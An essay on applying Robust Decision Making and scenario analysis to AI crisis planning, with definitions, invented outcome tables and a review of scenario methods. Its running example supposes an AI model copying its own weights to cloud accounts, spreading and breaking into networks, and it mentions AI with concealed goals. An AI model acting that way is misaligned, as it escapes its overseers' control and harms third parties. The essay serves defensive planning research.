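# Finding AI scenarios in which no strategy helps much, and deciding what to do about them

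## What it means for no strategy to help

People who plan for advanced AI do not know how fast the technology will develop, or how rival companies and governments will behave as it does. One way to plan is to write down many possible futures, try several courses of action in each, and look for actions that work well in most of them. Analysts of climate policy, and later of water supply, have worked this way since the 1990s, often using Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method developed at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Sometimes they find futures in which the result is poor whichever action they try. The analysis is often not enough to show that nothing can be done about those futures.

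Suppose a developer discovers one morning that its AI model has copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained system, and most of what anyone needs to run it) to rented machines at several cloud providers, under accounts that no employee opened. The copies are renting more machines and breaking into other networks. If there are only a few dozen copies, all at two cooperative providers, the best available action could perhaps delete every copy by the evening. If the copies are all over the world, stopping the AI "might require killing the internet, or large parts of it", according to a Vox article on RAND's research into the problem.

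That research includes Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a preliminary study of last resorts. He examined three options that one actor could in principle carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere, that can disable electronics on the ground; a shutdown of the global internet; and a specialised "tool AI" that would hunt the rogue one. According to a press summary, Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found that none of the three was reliable or effective, and that each came with catastrophic collateral damage and very high barriers to use.

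This bleak finding covers only three options. Other options may do better, and even a poor option may do much better than doing nothing. An analyst needs a few clearly defined terms to say which of these is true.

### The terms

A scenario is a specific combination of conditions that the actors receiving the advice do not control. In the example, it would fix conditions such as the number of copies, the speed at which they spread, and the willingness of the cloud providers to help. A strategy is a course of action open to a named actor or group of actors from a stated date. It usually combines several measures, such as closing the suspicious accounts and searching network traffic for further copies. The same factor can be part of one actor's strategy and part of another's scenario. For example, a laboratory can change the quality of its own security, but a foreign government cannot.

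The outcome is how well a strategy does in a scenario, on a measure the analyst chooses. The threshold, which someone also has to choose, is the level below which an outcome counts as bad.

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model linking actions to outcomes or the probabilities of its inputs. A bet on a die is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone agrees that each face has a one-in-six chance. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction for policy researchers, defines deep uncertainty as being able to list the possible futures but not rank them by likelihood. It goes too far in claiming that expected-utility reasoning, which weights each result by its probability, then becomes useless. An analyst can still calculate expected utility under several rival sets of probabilities and see whether the advice changes,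 as users of RDM often do.

### Three claims that sound alike

"No strategy works in this future" can mean three different claims. The table below illustrates each one for the case of the self-copying model. It uses invented outcome scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better and anything below 60 counts as bad.

| Scenario | Nothing new | Providers delete copies | Global internet shutdown | Best attainable outcome | Gain from strategy |
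|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies, cooperative providers | 30 | 85 | 40 | 85 | 55 |
| Many copies, slow providers | 10 | 45 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Copies on machines nobody can trace | 10 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Copies that soon run out of money | 80 | 82 | 40 | 82 | 2 |

The weakest claim is that one strategy fails. An internet shutdown fails in the top row, with a score of 40, but deleting the copies works well there. RDM analysts normally mean only this when they call a plan "vulnerable" to a scenario. For example, a water agency's plan misses its target in dry years, but a different plan might meet it.

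A stronger claim is that the outcome is bad under every strategy considered. If u(s, x) is the outcome of strategy s in scenario x, the best attainable outcome in x is the maximum of u(s, x) over those strategies. The scenario is persistently bad if this maximum is below the threshold T. Both middle rows meet this condition.

The remaining claim is that the best strategy barely improves on doing nothing new. "Nothing new" does not mean that everyone goes home; existing laws and ordinary security teams carry on as before. If s₀ stands for this baseline, the gain from strategy in scenario x is

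max u(s, x) − u(s₀, x).

Since the baseline is itself one of the considered strategies, the gain cannot fall below zero, although a particular action can certainly do worse than the baseline, as the internet shutdown does in the bottom row. A resistant scenario is persistently bad and also has a small gain. ("Persistently bad" and "resistant" are labels of convenience, not terms of art.)

A scenario can be persistently bad without being resistant, as the row with many copies and slow providers shows. Its best outcome, 45, is still below the threshold, but it is 35 points above the outcome if nobody does anything new. In a real emergency, a gap that size could be the difference between hospitals losing their computers for a week and losing them for a year. A planner who ignores this scenario because "we fail there anyway" gives up those 35 points. In the row with untraceable copies, by contrast,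 the best response adds only 3 points. A small gain is not alarming by itself. When the copies soon run out of money, strategy adds only 2 points because things go tolerably well without it.

Whether a scenario counts as persistently bad also depends on the threshold, but the gain does not. If the threshold is lowered from 60 to 40, the scenario with many copies and slow providers is no longer persistently bad, even though the world and the strategies haven't changed and the gain is still 35. A report that gives only the number of scenarios below a threshold therefore partly reflects where the threshold was set.

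By this standard, the press account of Vermeer's results gives some support to the claim that a future is persistently bad, for the options he examined. It does not establish resistance, which would require estimating what happens if nobody sets off the pulse, cuts the internet or releases the tool AI, and comparing that with the best of the three options.

### Whose strategies, from what date, by what measure

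Each of the claims is incomplete until the analyst names the actor. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, which RAND ran four times, in which participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. They assessed what a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for national security, discussed courses of action and recommended one. The strategies they considered were those of the US government. Several governments acting together have more strategies, and a single cloud provider has far fewer. It can inspect and close its own customers' accounts, but it cannot order a competitor to do the same. Adding strategies can raise the best attainable outcome but cannot lower it, because the original ones remain available. A future that is hopeless for one company may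 therefore be manageable for a coalition.

The same reasoning applies to the starting date. The officials in the RAND exercise began with an attack already under way. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends, among other things, that governments strengthen the protection of model weights and that developers adopt secure-by-design principles. Nobody can protect the weights from a theft that has already happened. If the scenario starts a year earlier, those measures become available and it may no longer be resistant, though whether they are worth adopting is a separate question.

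Whether a strategy helps also depends on how harm is measured. Vermeer's paper concerns threats to "human well-being or government continuity". A global internet shutdown might keep a government in office while cutting off payments, medical records and food distribution, so it could score well on continuity and terribly on well-being. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty to include disagreement over which consequences to count and how much weight to give them. Its author prefers to keep several measures separate rather than combine them early.

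Whether a scenario counts as resistant also depends on how finely the measure is graded. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats loss of control over AI as a matter of degree. If an analyst instead scores each run 1 when humans keep control and 0 when they lose it, every strategy in a persistently bad scenario scores 0, including the baseline. The gain is then 0, so the scenario automatically counts as resistant. This removes the distinction the table was built to show. Scoring the probability of keeping control, or the extent and duration of the loss, restores it.

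A usable version of the claim might be that, in this scenario, no strategy open to the US government from the day of the attack would keep deaths below a stated number, and the best strategy would save few more lives than existing arrangements. A critic can dispute each part of that claim.

### Robust Decision Making

RDM is a procedure for producing and testing statements of this kind without first fixing the probabilities. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives its aim as better decisions, as opposed to better predictions. It goes round in a cycle:

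1. Frame the problem. The analysts and the people who must decide agree on the objectives, the available actions, the uncertain conditions and a model that connects them.
2. Simulate. The analysts run the model for each strategy in each of a large number of scenarios and store the results.
3. Find the failures. They search the results for the conditions under which a strategy misses its goals, with statistical tools that look for what the failures have in common.
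4. Revise. They change the strategy, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and an action to take when it appears, and run the test again.

In an early application, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for low-emission technology. Using a model with thirty uncertain inputs, they compared four strategies (neither instrument, the tax alone, the subsidy alone, and both) across 1,611 futures and found the combination robust. They included only futures in which the model reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy market shares, yet projected mid-century emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten. Analysts of self-copying AI have no such record for ruling out bad models, so their range of admissible futures is likely to be even wider and harder to defend.

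The method grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of combat. In 1982, as a British task force began a voyage of about two months to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models existed to give insight. That raised the question of what the insight was worth if nobody trusted the predictions.

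Bankes (1993) distinguished two uses of a model in "Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis". A consolidative model brings together the known facts and, once validated, can stand in for the real system. Analysts use an exploratory model to work out what follows from many sets of assumptions, without favouring any of them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) built a method of policy analysis on exploratory models in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, the RAND report MR-1626. Groves and Lempert (2007) showed how analysts could derive a few policy-relevant scenarios from a large database of runs, instead of having a workshop make them up in advance. The approach is now well established in climate work. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) traces its history in the reports of the UN's climate panel.

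In RDM, analysts respond to a strategy's failure by trying to design a better one. A persistently bad scenario is one where strategies still do badly when the analysts stop redesigning them, and they may have stopped because the budget ran out. Lempert and Collins (2007) also caution that decision-makers without a rich set of options may have little opportunity to develop a robust strategy. Governments facing an AI that has already spread may well be in that position.

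### The move to AI governance

The proposal to use these methods on AI came from online AI safety forums. *Rebooting AI Governance*, posted on LessWrong in August 2023, recommended building a model, preferably one that simulates companies, regulators and the public as separate agents, then using a search algorithm to find promising combinations of policies and testing those combinations in tens of thousands of scenarios. It listed possible uncertainties, such as the pace of capability gains and the number of secret laboratories, and possible policies, such as licences, audits and tracking of the chip supply chain. It described all this as a rough and preliminary attempt. A reader who asked whether anybody had done it, even with a very simple model, was told that nobody had. Earlier modelling of AI governance had mostly used game theory and conventional macroeconomics.

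Three years later, the situation had hardly changed. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 forum post, proposes a software project or consultancy to do computational exploratory modelling of AI governance. Its author had seen games, models of particular research questions and many probability forecasts, but no modelling of this kind. The post illustrates RDM with the board game Othello. An analyst tests two simple rules of play over a few billion games, finds that one is terrible and that the other starts to go wrong in the endgame, and prepares for those positions. The player loses anyway, and a test of two rules cannot show whether a third would have won or the position was already lost.

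No full RDM study of AI governance appears to have been published by October 2026, though several studies have come close. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) is structured like one. It compares several policies for delegating decisions to AI within an organisation, using identical simulated paths in which the AI is degraded, noisy, improving or reliable. The best-developed policy withdraws authority from the AI as the evidence about it worsens. But the uncertainty is not deep, because the experimenters know which conditions they have simulated and the policy updates explicit probabilities.

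*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) is about public policy on the harm that generative AI could do to the American media by 2029. The researchers instruct language models to act as a panel of five judges and rate written scenarios for severity, magnitude and plausibility. They compared several models to find the one whose ratings were closest to those of human raters. This is a sensible check, but it only shows that the model rates scenarios as people do and doesn't test whether the policies in them would work.

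Other efforts don't use simulation. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) uses fifteen handwritten scenarios in five groups. Each group escalates from AI as an aid to AI as a substitute, for instance from help with drafting to an AI that completes a whole semester's work by itself. The scenarios are based on a table of 27 sources about what AI can do, and each scenario had to pass a screen on eight criteria. The paper aims to find where university policies break, which would show that one strategy fails. Balzer (2026) describes a set of six futures methods that the Odyssean Institute, a group the 2023 proposal's author was associated with, has applied to AI governance in India.

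Writers on AI risk have also noticed this gap. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) counts simulation among the most underused tools in AI governance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that comprehensive risk modelling for AI is still at an early stage, and that researchers often build scenarios and quantify risks in separate lines of work. An RDM study has to combine the two, with a number for every strategy in every scenario.

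## Building the table of scenarios, strategies and outcomes

The invented table in the previous section had four scenarios, and two strategies besides the baseline. A real study needs a much larger table, which analysts build in six steps: they choose the uncertain conditions, combine them into scenarios, remove contradictory combinations, list the strategies, choose an outcome measure and fill in the cells. Mistakes in the first three steps are the hardest to notice, because scenarios that analysts leave out don't appear in the results.

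### Choosing the conditions

A condition belongs in the table if it is uncertain, affects how well some strategy works, and is outside the control of the actors receiving the advice. For AI, candidates include the pace of progress, the number of companies at the frontier and the willingness of rival governments to cooperate. Each condition needs a short list of values, defined precisely enough that two analysts would put the same future in the same row.

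Loosely defined terms can change which strategies people recommend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that players in wargames held in 2024 recommended very different policies depending on how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how much lead time they thought they had. The review defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It also separates three dates that people often confuse: when a capability first exists, when products widely use it, and when it measurably affects society. "AGI in 2030" could mean any of the three, and a strategy that works after the first date may be too late after the third.

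Every added condition multiplies the number of rows. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios, estimates that people can reason through the combinations by hand for at most about four to six conditions. It cites as an example Hua and Belfield's study of whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. Their variables combine in 486 ways, so they judged the law against nearly every variable separately. Varying one condition at a time misses failures that occur only when conditions combine. For example, a government's plan might survive very fast AI progress or an uncooperative rival on its own, but fail when it faces both.

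### Writing scenarios by hand

In a conventional scenario exercise, a small group of experts meets, picks the most important drivers of change and writes stories about a few possible futures. The oil company Shell made the practice famous in the early 1970s. Its scenarios ranged from uninterrupted growth to oil-producing states restricting supply, so its managers had already thought through a disruption when the 1973 embargo came. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) list the weaknesses of this method: a workshop has time for only a few factors, it usually produces three to five narratives, and all of them reflect the biases of its members, who tend to write futures that feel familiar.

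The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a good example of a small narrative set. It scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: AI capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It then describes five futures. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but openly available models nearly catch up with closed ones and misuse spreads. In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but humans are kept in the loop. In "Transformation Economy", AI is similarly capable and humans are pushed out of the loop. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and some systems have concealed goals.

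The narratives include no policy response by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against them. This is right for the rows of a table, since the responses belong in the columns. The narratives also include no likelihoods.

For the first edition of the set, developed in 2023, the Government Office for Science combined two extremes on each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible scenarios. The team removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps broadly the same framework, but it splits off labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty and has rewritten narratives.

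The document describes five of the 15,625 combinations that its six five-point scales allow. The vote dropped eight futures that had passed the plausibility check. That is sensible for a document that busy officials have to read, but any of the eight could have been the one in which every policy fails. The narratives also generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, although the document acknowledges that high capability and low adoption could occur together, for instance if access is tightly restricted or the law limits use.

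A small set also makes it hard to tell why a strategy fails. "Take-Off" is the only narrative with AI at the highest level of capability, and it also has poor security and an arms race between the United States and China. If every British policy did badly in "Take-Off", nobody could tell whether the capability, the poor security or the race was the cause, because no other narrative changes only one of them.

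A long, detailed narrative can also be implausible as a whole even when each step is plausible. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole story has about a 35% chance. Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows one path from current AI to systems that improve themselves. Sceptics raise this objection, while defenders say that the detail forces critics to name the step they don't believe.

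### Combining everything and removing contradictions

Morphological analysis produces scenarios without anyone having to imagine them first. The analyst lists the possible values of each condition, forms every combination, and then checks the values in pairs. If two values cannot coexist, the analyst deletes every combination that contains both. The remaining combinations are the scenarios.

The list of scenarios can be enormous. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian, Ventura and Bailey defined 14 conditions with a total of 47 values, enough for 15,116,544 scenarios. They surveyed experts about each condition and used the answers to reduce the list to four scenarios that represented clusters of expert opinion. These four are only as informative about the future as the experts' forecasts. The method is also poorly suited to finding unpleasant surprises, because a future that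 few experts expect is unlikely to form a cluster.

Checking conditions only in pairs can miss impossible scenarios. Suppose one condition is that the United States holds 40% of the world's AI chips, another is that China does, and a third is that the Gulf states do. Any two of these are compatible, but all three add up to 120%.

They can also be too strict, which is worse for this purpose. If every condition has two values, ruling out one pair of values deletes a quarter of all scenarios. An analyst would lose that many by wrongly deciding that highly capable AI must be widely adopted.

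### Keeping combinations whose parts support one another

Cross-impact balance sets a stricter test. A scenario must avoid contradiction, and each of its conditions must also be the one that the others favour most. Experts give a score, usually from −3 to +3, for how strongly each value of one condition promotes or hinders each value of another. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a preprint on Germany's energy transition, set out the calculation. If z is a scenario and zᵢ is the value of condition i in it, the support for value l of condition j is

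θⱼ,ₗ(z) = Σ Cᵢ→ⱼ(zᵢ, l), summed over every condition i other than j,

where C is the table of experts' scores. The scenario is consistent if, for every condition, the value it contains has at least as much support as any alternative.

A small invented example shows how the test works. It has three conditions: the race between AI developers is fierce or mild, their security is weak or strong, and governments cooperate or don't. Each row shows how one value influences the others.

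| Influence of | Weak security | Strong security | Fierce race | Mild race | No cooperation | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce race | +2 | −2 | | | +2 | −2 |
| Mild race | −1 | +1 | | | −1 | +1 |
| No cooperation | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Cooperation | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | | |

Security doesn't influence the other two conditions here, so it has no rows. In the scenario with a fierce race, strong security and no cooperation, the fierce race gives weak security +2 and strong security −2, and the lack of cooperation adds nothing to either. The scenario fails the test because it assumes strong security when weak security has more support.

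Only two of the eight possible combinations pass. In one, the race is fierce, security is weak and governments don't cooperate. In the other, all three are reversed. Morphological analysis would keep more. For example, an analyst might rule out only the combinations that pair a fierce race with cooperation, which leaves six, including one with a fierce race and strong security. That future is unusual, but a frightened government could bring it about by ordering developers to tighten security around their models.

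So cross-impact balance tends to miss mixed futures, in which something has pushed one condition away from where the others would take it. Ross and Ross acknowledge a version of this limit. They add random shocks to the scores to see which scenarios remain consistent, but they say the method still does not model breaks with the existing regime. A sudden jump in AI capability could be such a break. Ross and Ross also warn that a scenario can pass the arithmetic test and still not make a coherent story.

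The scoring is also laborious. Their energy study has 15 conditions with three values each, which requires 1,890 scores. They had one language model play a panel of five experts, who argued over each item before agreeing on a result. This produced more than 250,000 words of transcript that anyone can check. But because one model played all five experts, their opinions are not independent and they may share the same blind spots.

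An analyst looking for persistently bad scenarios should probably begin with morphological analysis and delete as few scenarios as possible. A silly scenario takes some computing time, but someone will notice it if it appears among the failures, whereas nobody will find a bad scenario that has been left out. The cross-impact scores are still useful as a label on each row, showing which bad futures would sustain themselves and which would need outside pressure to persist. The analyst can write narratives last, to explain the bad futures to people who will not read a table.

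Both systematic methods describe an end state but leave out the order of events, even though that order can determine which strategies are available. "Model weights stolen" and "strong security" can both be true of 2030, but it matters a great deal whether the theft came first. Abdelwahed and colleagues generate sequences instead. They specify which events can happen and when, and a program finds every outcome that a limited number of events can reach. In a test on six countries as they stood in January 2021, there were 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace between pairs of countries, and the program reached eight of them within five events. All three wars that broke out among those countries by January 2026 appeared in the results. But the researchers built the model after these wars had started, so the test is weaker than a real forecast.

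### Strategies, outcomes and the contents of the cells

A strategy usually combines several measures, so the number of columns grows as quickly as the number of rows. Ten measures give 1,024 possible combinations, including the baseline, which uses none of them. Leaving out a good combination can make a future look worse than it is, a problem covered in a later section.

The outcome measure needs a time horizon as well as a unit. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year compounds to about 63% over a century. Over ten years, the cumulative risk is under 10%. A strategy that holds the risk at 1% a year could therefore pass on a ten-year measure and fail badly on a hundred-year one.

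AI studies fall furthest behind climate studies in filling in the cells, because climate researchers have models to run. Sarma and colleagues found no model with validated parameters that links what AI can do to what happens to society. Most of the influential forecasting models come from a single team or one person, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance also doesn't help an official work out whether a particular action would change that chance. The review recommends asking forecasters conditional questions instead, such as how a trajectory would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. Each answer could fill a cell.

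It is not a systematic review, and language models wrote most of its text under the researchers' direction. It concentrates on forecasting and covers scenario analysis only briefly, in an appendix. Its list of gaps is probably incomplete.

Without a model, analysts can ask people to rate how well a strategy would work. Nobody has yet stopped an AI that has spread around the world, and such ratings can be badly wrong even when people have relevant experience. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had become 19% slower.

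### A pilot with government capabilities

The closest thing to such a table for severe AI crises is in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to know which capabilities a government should build when it cannot predict which crisis will come. They borrowed the approach from defence and homeland security, where planners work out what they would need in each scenario, then look for capabilities that many scenarios require.

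An American precedent shows how much the choice of scenarios matters. Of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the US government used to draw up its list of emergency capabilities, 12 concerned terrorism, and the list leaned towards terrorism as a result. Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this by fixing the dimensions of variation in advance. They chose four classes of threat and three two-valued axes for each:

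| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not improved itself recursively |
| Power concentration | Intended or unintended | Actor is authorised or not | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Actor is authorised or not | Access is concentrated or diffuse |
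| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Access is concentrated or diffuse | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a published scenario to fit each one. When several fitted, they preferred the more severe. The library therefore leans towards severe cases on purpose, so the share of its scenarios with a given outcome is not the probability of that outcome. The axes also omit warning time, which could easily determine whether a response works.

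Four classes of eight should make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the full matrix as 65 capabilities by 28 scenarios, and a comparison with the UK government's five narratives covers 29. The authors do not explain the difference. Two of the shares they publish, 0.04 and 0.32, match one and nine scenarios out of 28, while no whole number of scenarios out of 29 or 32 rounds to 0.04. Assuming the shares come from simple counts, 28 seems the most likely size of the library they rated.

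The 65 capabilities each combine an action with a target, such as immediate containment applied to deployed AI systems. Raters answer three yes/no questions, which the authors call gates, and then use two three-point scales:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater leaves the rest blank.
- **Deployable:** could a generally competent government use it in time without special preparation?
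- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it?
- **Effectiveness:** from negligible, where the outcome is no different from taking no action, to major, where the capability changes the course of the crisis.
- **Externalities:** from ordinary financial and operating costs to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

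The timing rule sets the moments in a scenario at which the rater judges a capability. Suppose the capability is cutting off an AI model that has copied itself to rented cloud machines. The rater divides the scenario into moments and, starting with the earliest, asks whether a cut-off is needed yet, whether a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and whether the cut-off could reach the copies. The rater judges effectiveness, necessity and externalities at the first moment when all three answers are yes. To judge whether an unprepared government could carry out the cut-off, the rater moves forward to the last moment before delay makes it less effective or more harmful.

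Raters also assume that capabilities earlier in the chain are missing and later ones are present. For the cut-off, they might assume that the government has no monitoring system to find the copies but has a team to repair the damage afterwards. This convention makes ratings easier to compare, but no one can add them up because each assumes a different set of other capabilities.

The full exercise would mean rating 65 capabilities against each scenario, or 1,820 pairs if the library has 28 scenarios. The researchers themselves rated 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice. They describe the results as illustrative and do not hold them strongly.

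With that warning in mind, the gap between needing a capability and being able to use it without preparation was widest for loss of control, at 62%, and power concentration, at 57%. It was 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do some of what is needed. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules for setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of the scenarios. Even containing deployed systems, which qualified most often, did so in only 32%.

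Mengesha and colleagues also counted the indispensable capabilities in each scenario, meaning those that are applicable, necessary and at least partly effective. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. If those ratings are right, a government with 11 of the 12 could still fail. The real number of indispensable capabilities could be higher, because another 52 capabilities remain unrated.

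At the other extreme, the power-concentration scenario "Winning the AGI Race" (PC-04) had no indispensable capability. The paper suggests that its list may be missing the capability that matters, or that the scenario may not be a problem for crisis response. The second explanation seems plausible for a race that somebody wins over several years, because the emergency may have no clear start.

A third possible reason for a zero is that a capability counts as necessary only if nothing can replace it. If a government could handle a crisis equally well in two different ways, neither would count as necessary, and the scenario would score zero even though it was manageable. The authors say nothing they rated in PC-04 is decisive, which makes this explanation less likely there, but the count alone cannot rule it out.

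### The missing column

Neither PC-04 nor the loss-of-control scenarios are known to be persistently bad, because the researchers rated capabilities one at a time, not the outcome when a government uses the best combination of them. A scenario that needs 12 capabilities might turn out very well or terribly for a government that has all 12. A measure that cut deaths from ten million to five million could get the top rating for effectiveness because it would change the course of a crisis, but few people would call five million deaths acceptable.

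Adding one column for the outcome under the best combination of capabilities would separate these cases. Raters wouldn't have to rate every combination, which would mean 8,192 ratings for 13 capabilities. They could instead suppose that the government has all 65 capabilities from the start, uses whichever it likes and uses them well. If the outcome is still below the threshold, the scenario is persistently bad as far as this list of capabilities goes. Calculating the gain from strategy also requires the outcome if the government does nothing new, rated on the same scale. The pilot's effectiveness scale refers to taking no action, but it doesn't record how bad that would be.

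For 28 scenarios, the two outcomes would add 56 judgements per rater to the 1,820 pairs in the full matrix. Another 28 judgements could cover a government with only the capabilities it could use today. The difference between that outcome and the one with all 65 would show how much preparation could achieve in each scenario. Raters would find these judgements harder than the existing ones, because they would have to imagine dozens of measures interacting in a crisis that has never happened. A crisis game or a simple simulation of a few scenarios could at least show whether their answers are reasonable.

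## Measuring how much the best strategy helps

Once the table has a number in every cell, the analyst can calculate how good the result could be in each scenario and how much of it depends on choosing well. As before, u(s, x) is the outcome of strategy s in scenario x, and s₀ is the baseline of doing nothing new. Three formulas cover most of what follows:

- Best attainable outcome: B(x) = max u(s, x), over all the strategies considered.
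- Gain from strategy: G(x) = B(x) − u(s₀, x).
- Regret: R(s, x) = B(x) − u(s, x).

The regret R(s, x) is how many points strategy s scores below the best strategy for scenario x. The gain is the regret of the baseline, which is doing nothing new. So if a strategy does at least as well as the baseline in a scenario, its regret there is at most the gain.

The invented table below uses a scale from 0 to 100, and anything under 50 counts as bad.

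| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 40 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Strategy A | 80 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| Strategy B | 70 | 65 | 11 | 45 |
| Strategy C | 60 | 55 | 14 | 35 |
| Best attainable outcome | 80 | 65 | 14 | 45 |
| Gain from strategy | 40 | 45 | 4 | 30 |

Scenarios 3 and 4 are both persistently bad, because their best attainable outcomes are 14 and 45. But the gain is 4 in scenario 3 and 30 in scenario 4, so only scenario 3 is resistant. It would be true to write that "every strategy fails in two of the four futures", but readers would not learn that strategy B triples the score in scenario 4.

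The subtraction treats a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale, and it doesn't show how much a point is worth. If the score were the percentage of people who survive in a country of 50 million, the small gain of four points in scenario 3 would be two million lives. So the best strategy can still be valuable in a resistant scenario.

The level and the gain can fall together. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a climate-economy model in which warming can set off an irreversible change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The model calculates the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more unit of emissions and therefore also the benefit of avoiding it. This benefit is high before the change begins, since cutting emissions might prevent or delay it. Once the change has begun, the outlook is worse, with most of the damage still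 to come, and the benefit of a further cut drops sharply. The benefit can rise again if passing one tipping point makes others more likely.

### Four rules for choosing a strategy

Nobody knows which scenario will occur, so the analyst has to recommend one strategy for all four. There are many rules for doing this, and four of them are enough to show the problem:

1. **Maximin:** choose the strategy whose worst outcome, min u(s, x), is highest.
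2. **Minimax regret:** choose the strategy whose largest regret, max R(s, x), is smallest.
3. **Share above the threshold:** choose the strategy with u(s, x) ≥ T in the largest share of scenarios, where T is the threshold.
4. **Expected value:** choose the strategy with the highest Σ p(x) u(s, x), where p(x) is the probability of scenario x.

With equal probabilities for the expected value, the strategies score as follows:

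| Strategy | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Share at 50 or above | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 45 | 0% | 21.25 |
| A | 12 | 35 | 25% | 35.5 |
| B | 11 | 10 | 50% | 47.75 |
| C | 14 | 20 | 50% | 41 |

C wins under maximin, which compares strategies only on their worst outcomes. Every strategy does worst in scenario 3, so that scenario alone determines the ranking, even though the choice of strategy matters least there. C scores 14 in it and B scores 11. B is ten points better than C in each of the other scenarios, but this doesn't affect the ranking. Even A ranks above B, despite being 35 points behind it in scenario 2. Without scenario 3, B would win, with a worst outcome of 45 against 35 for C.

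Maximin is defensible when an opponent can see the chosen strategy and then bring about whichever scenario hurts most. If three points near the bottom of the scale are worth more than ten near the top, the analyst should correct the scale before applying any rule, including maximin.

B wins under minimax regret. Its regrets in the four scenarios are 10, 0, 3 and 0, while C's are 20, 10, 0 and 10 and A's are 0, 35, 2 and 25. Scenario 3 has almost no influence on this result because every strategy fails about equally badly there. If all four outcomes in scenario 3 fell by another ten points, to between 0 and 4, every regret would stay the same. A report that gave only B's largest regret, 10, would look reassuring but leave out that B's outcome in scenario 3 is only 11.

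Scenario 3 would influence the choice again if somebody found a strategy that worked there. Suppose strategy D scores 40 in scenario 3 and 10 in the others. B's regret in scenario 3 rises from 3 to 29 and C's from 0 to 26, so C now has the smallest maximum regret and minimax regret favors it. Nobody would choose D, whose own largest regret is 70, and the outcomes of B and C haven't changed. Critics of minimax regret object to this odd result, in which an option nobody wants reverses the ranking of two others. In this case the reversal at least reflects a real change, because the gain in scenario 3 has risen from 4 to 30 and the scenario is no longer resistant. A sensible analyst would try to combine D with B instead of switching to C.

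Under the third rule, B and C tie at 50%. Scenarios 3 and 4 count as failures for both, so the rule ignores B's ten-point advantage in scenario 4 and C's three-point advantage in scenario 3. The score also makes B look mediocre, although no strategy on the list reaches 50 in more scenarios than B.

B has the highest expected value if all four scenarios are equally likely. The analyst can also work out which probabilities would change the answer. C overtakes B only if scenario 3 has a probability above 10/13, or about 77%. A overtakes B if scenario 1 has a probability above about two-thirds and the others share the rest equally. People who disagree about the exact probabilities may still agree that neither condition holds. But a strategy that scores about 48 in every scenario could also average 47.75, so the average doesn't reveal the score of 11.

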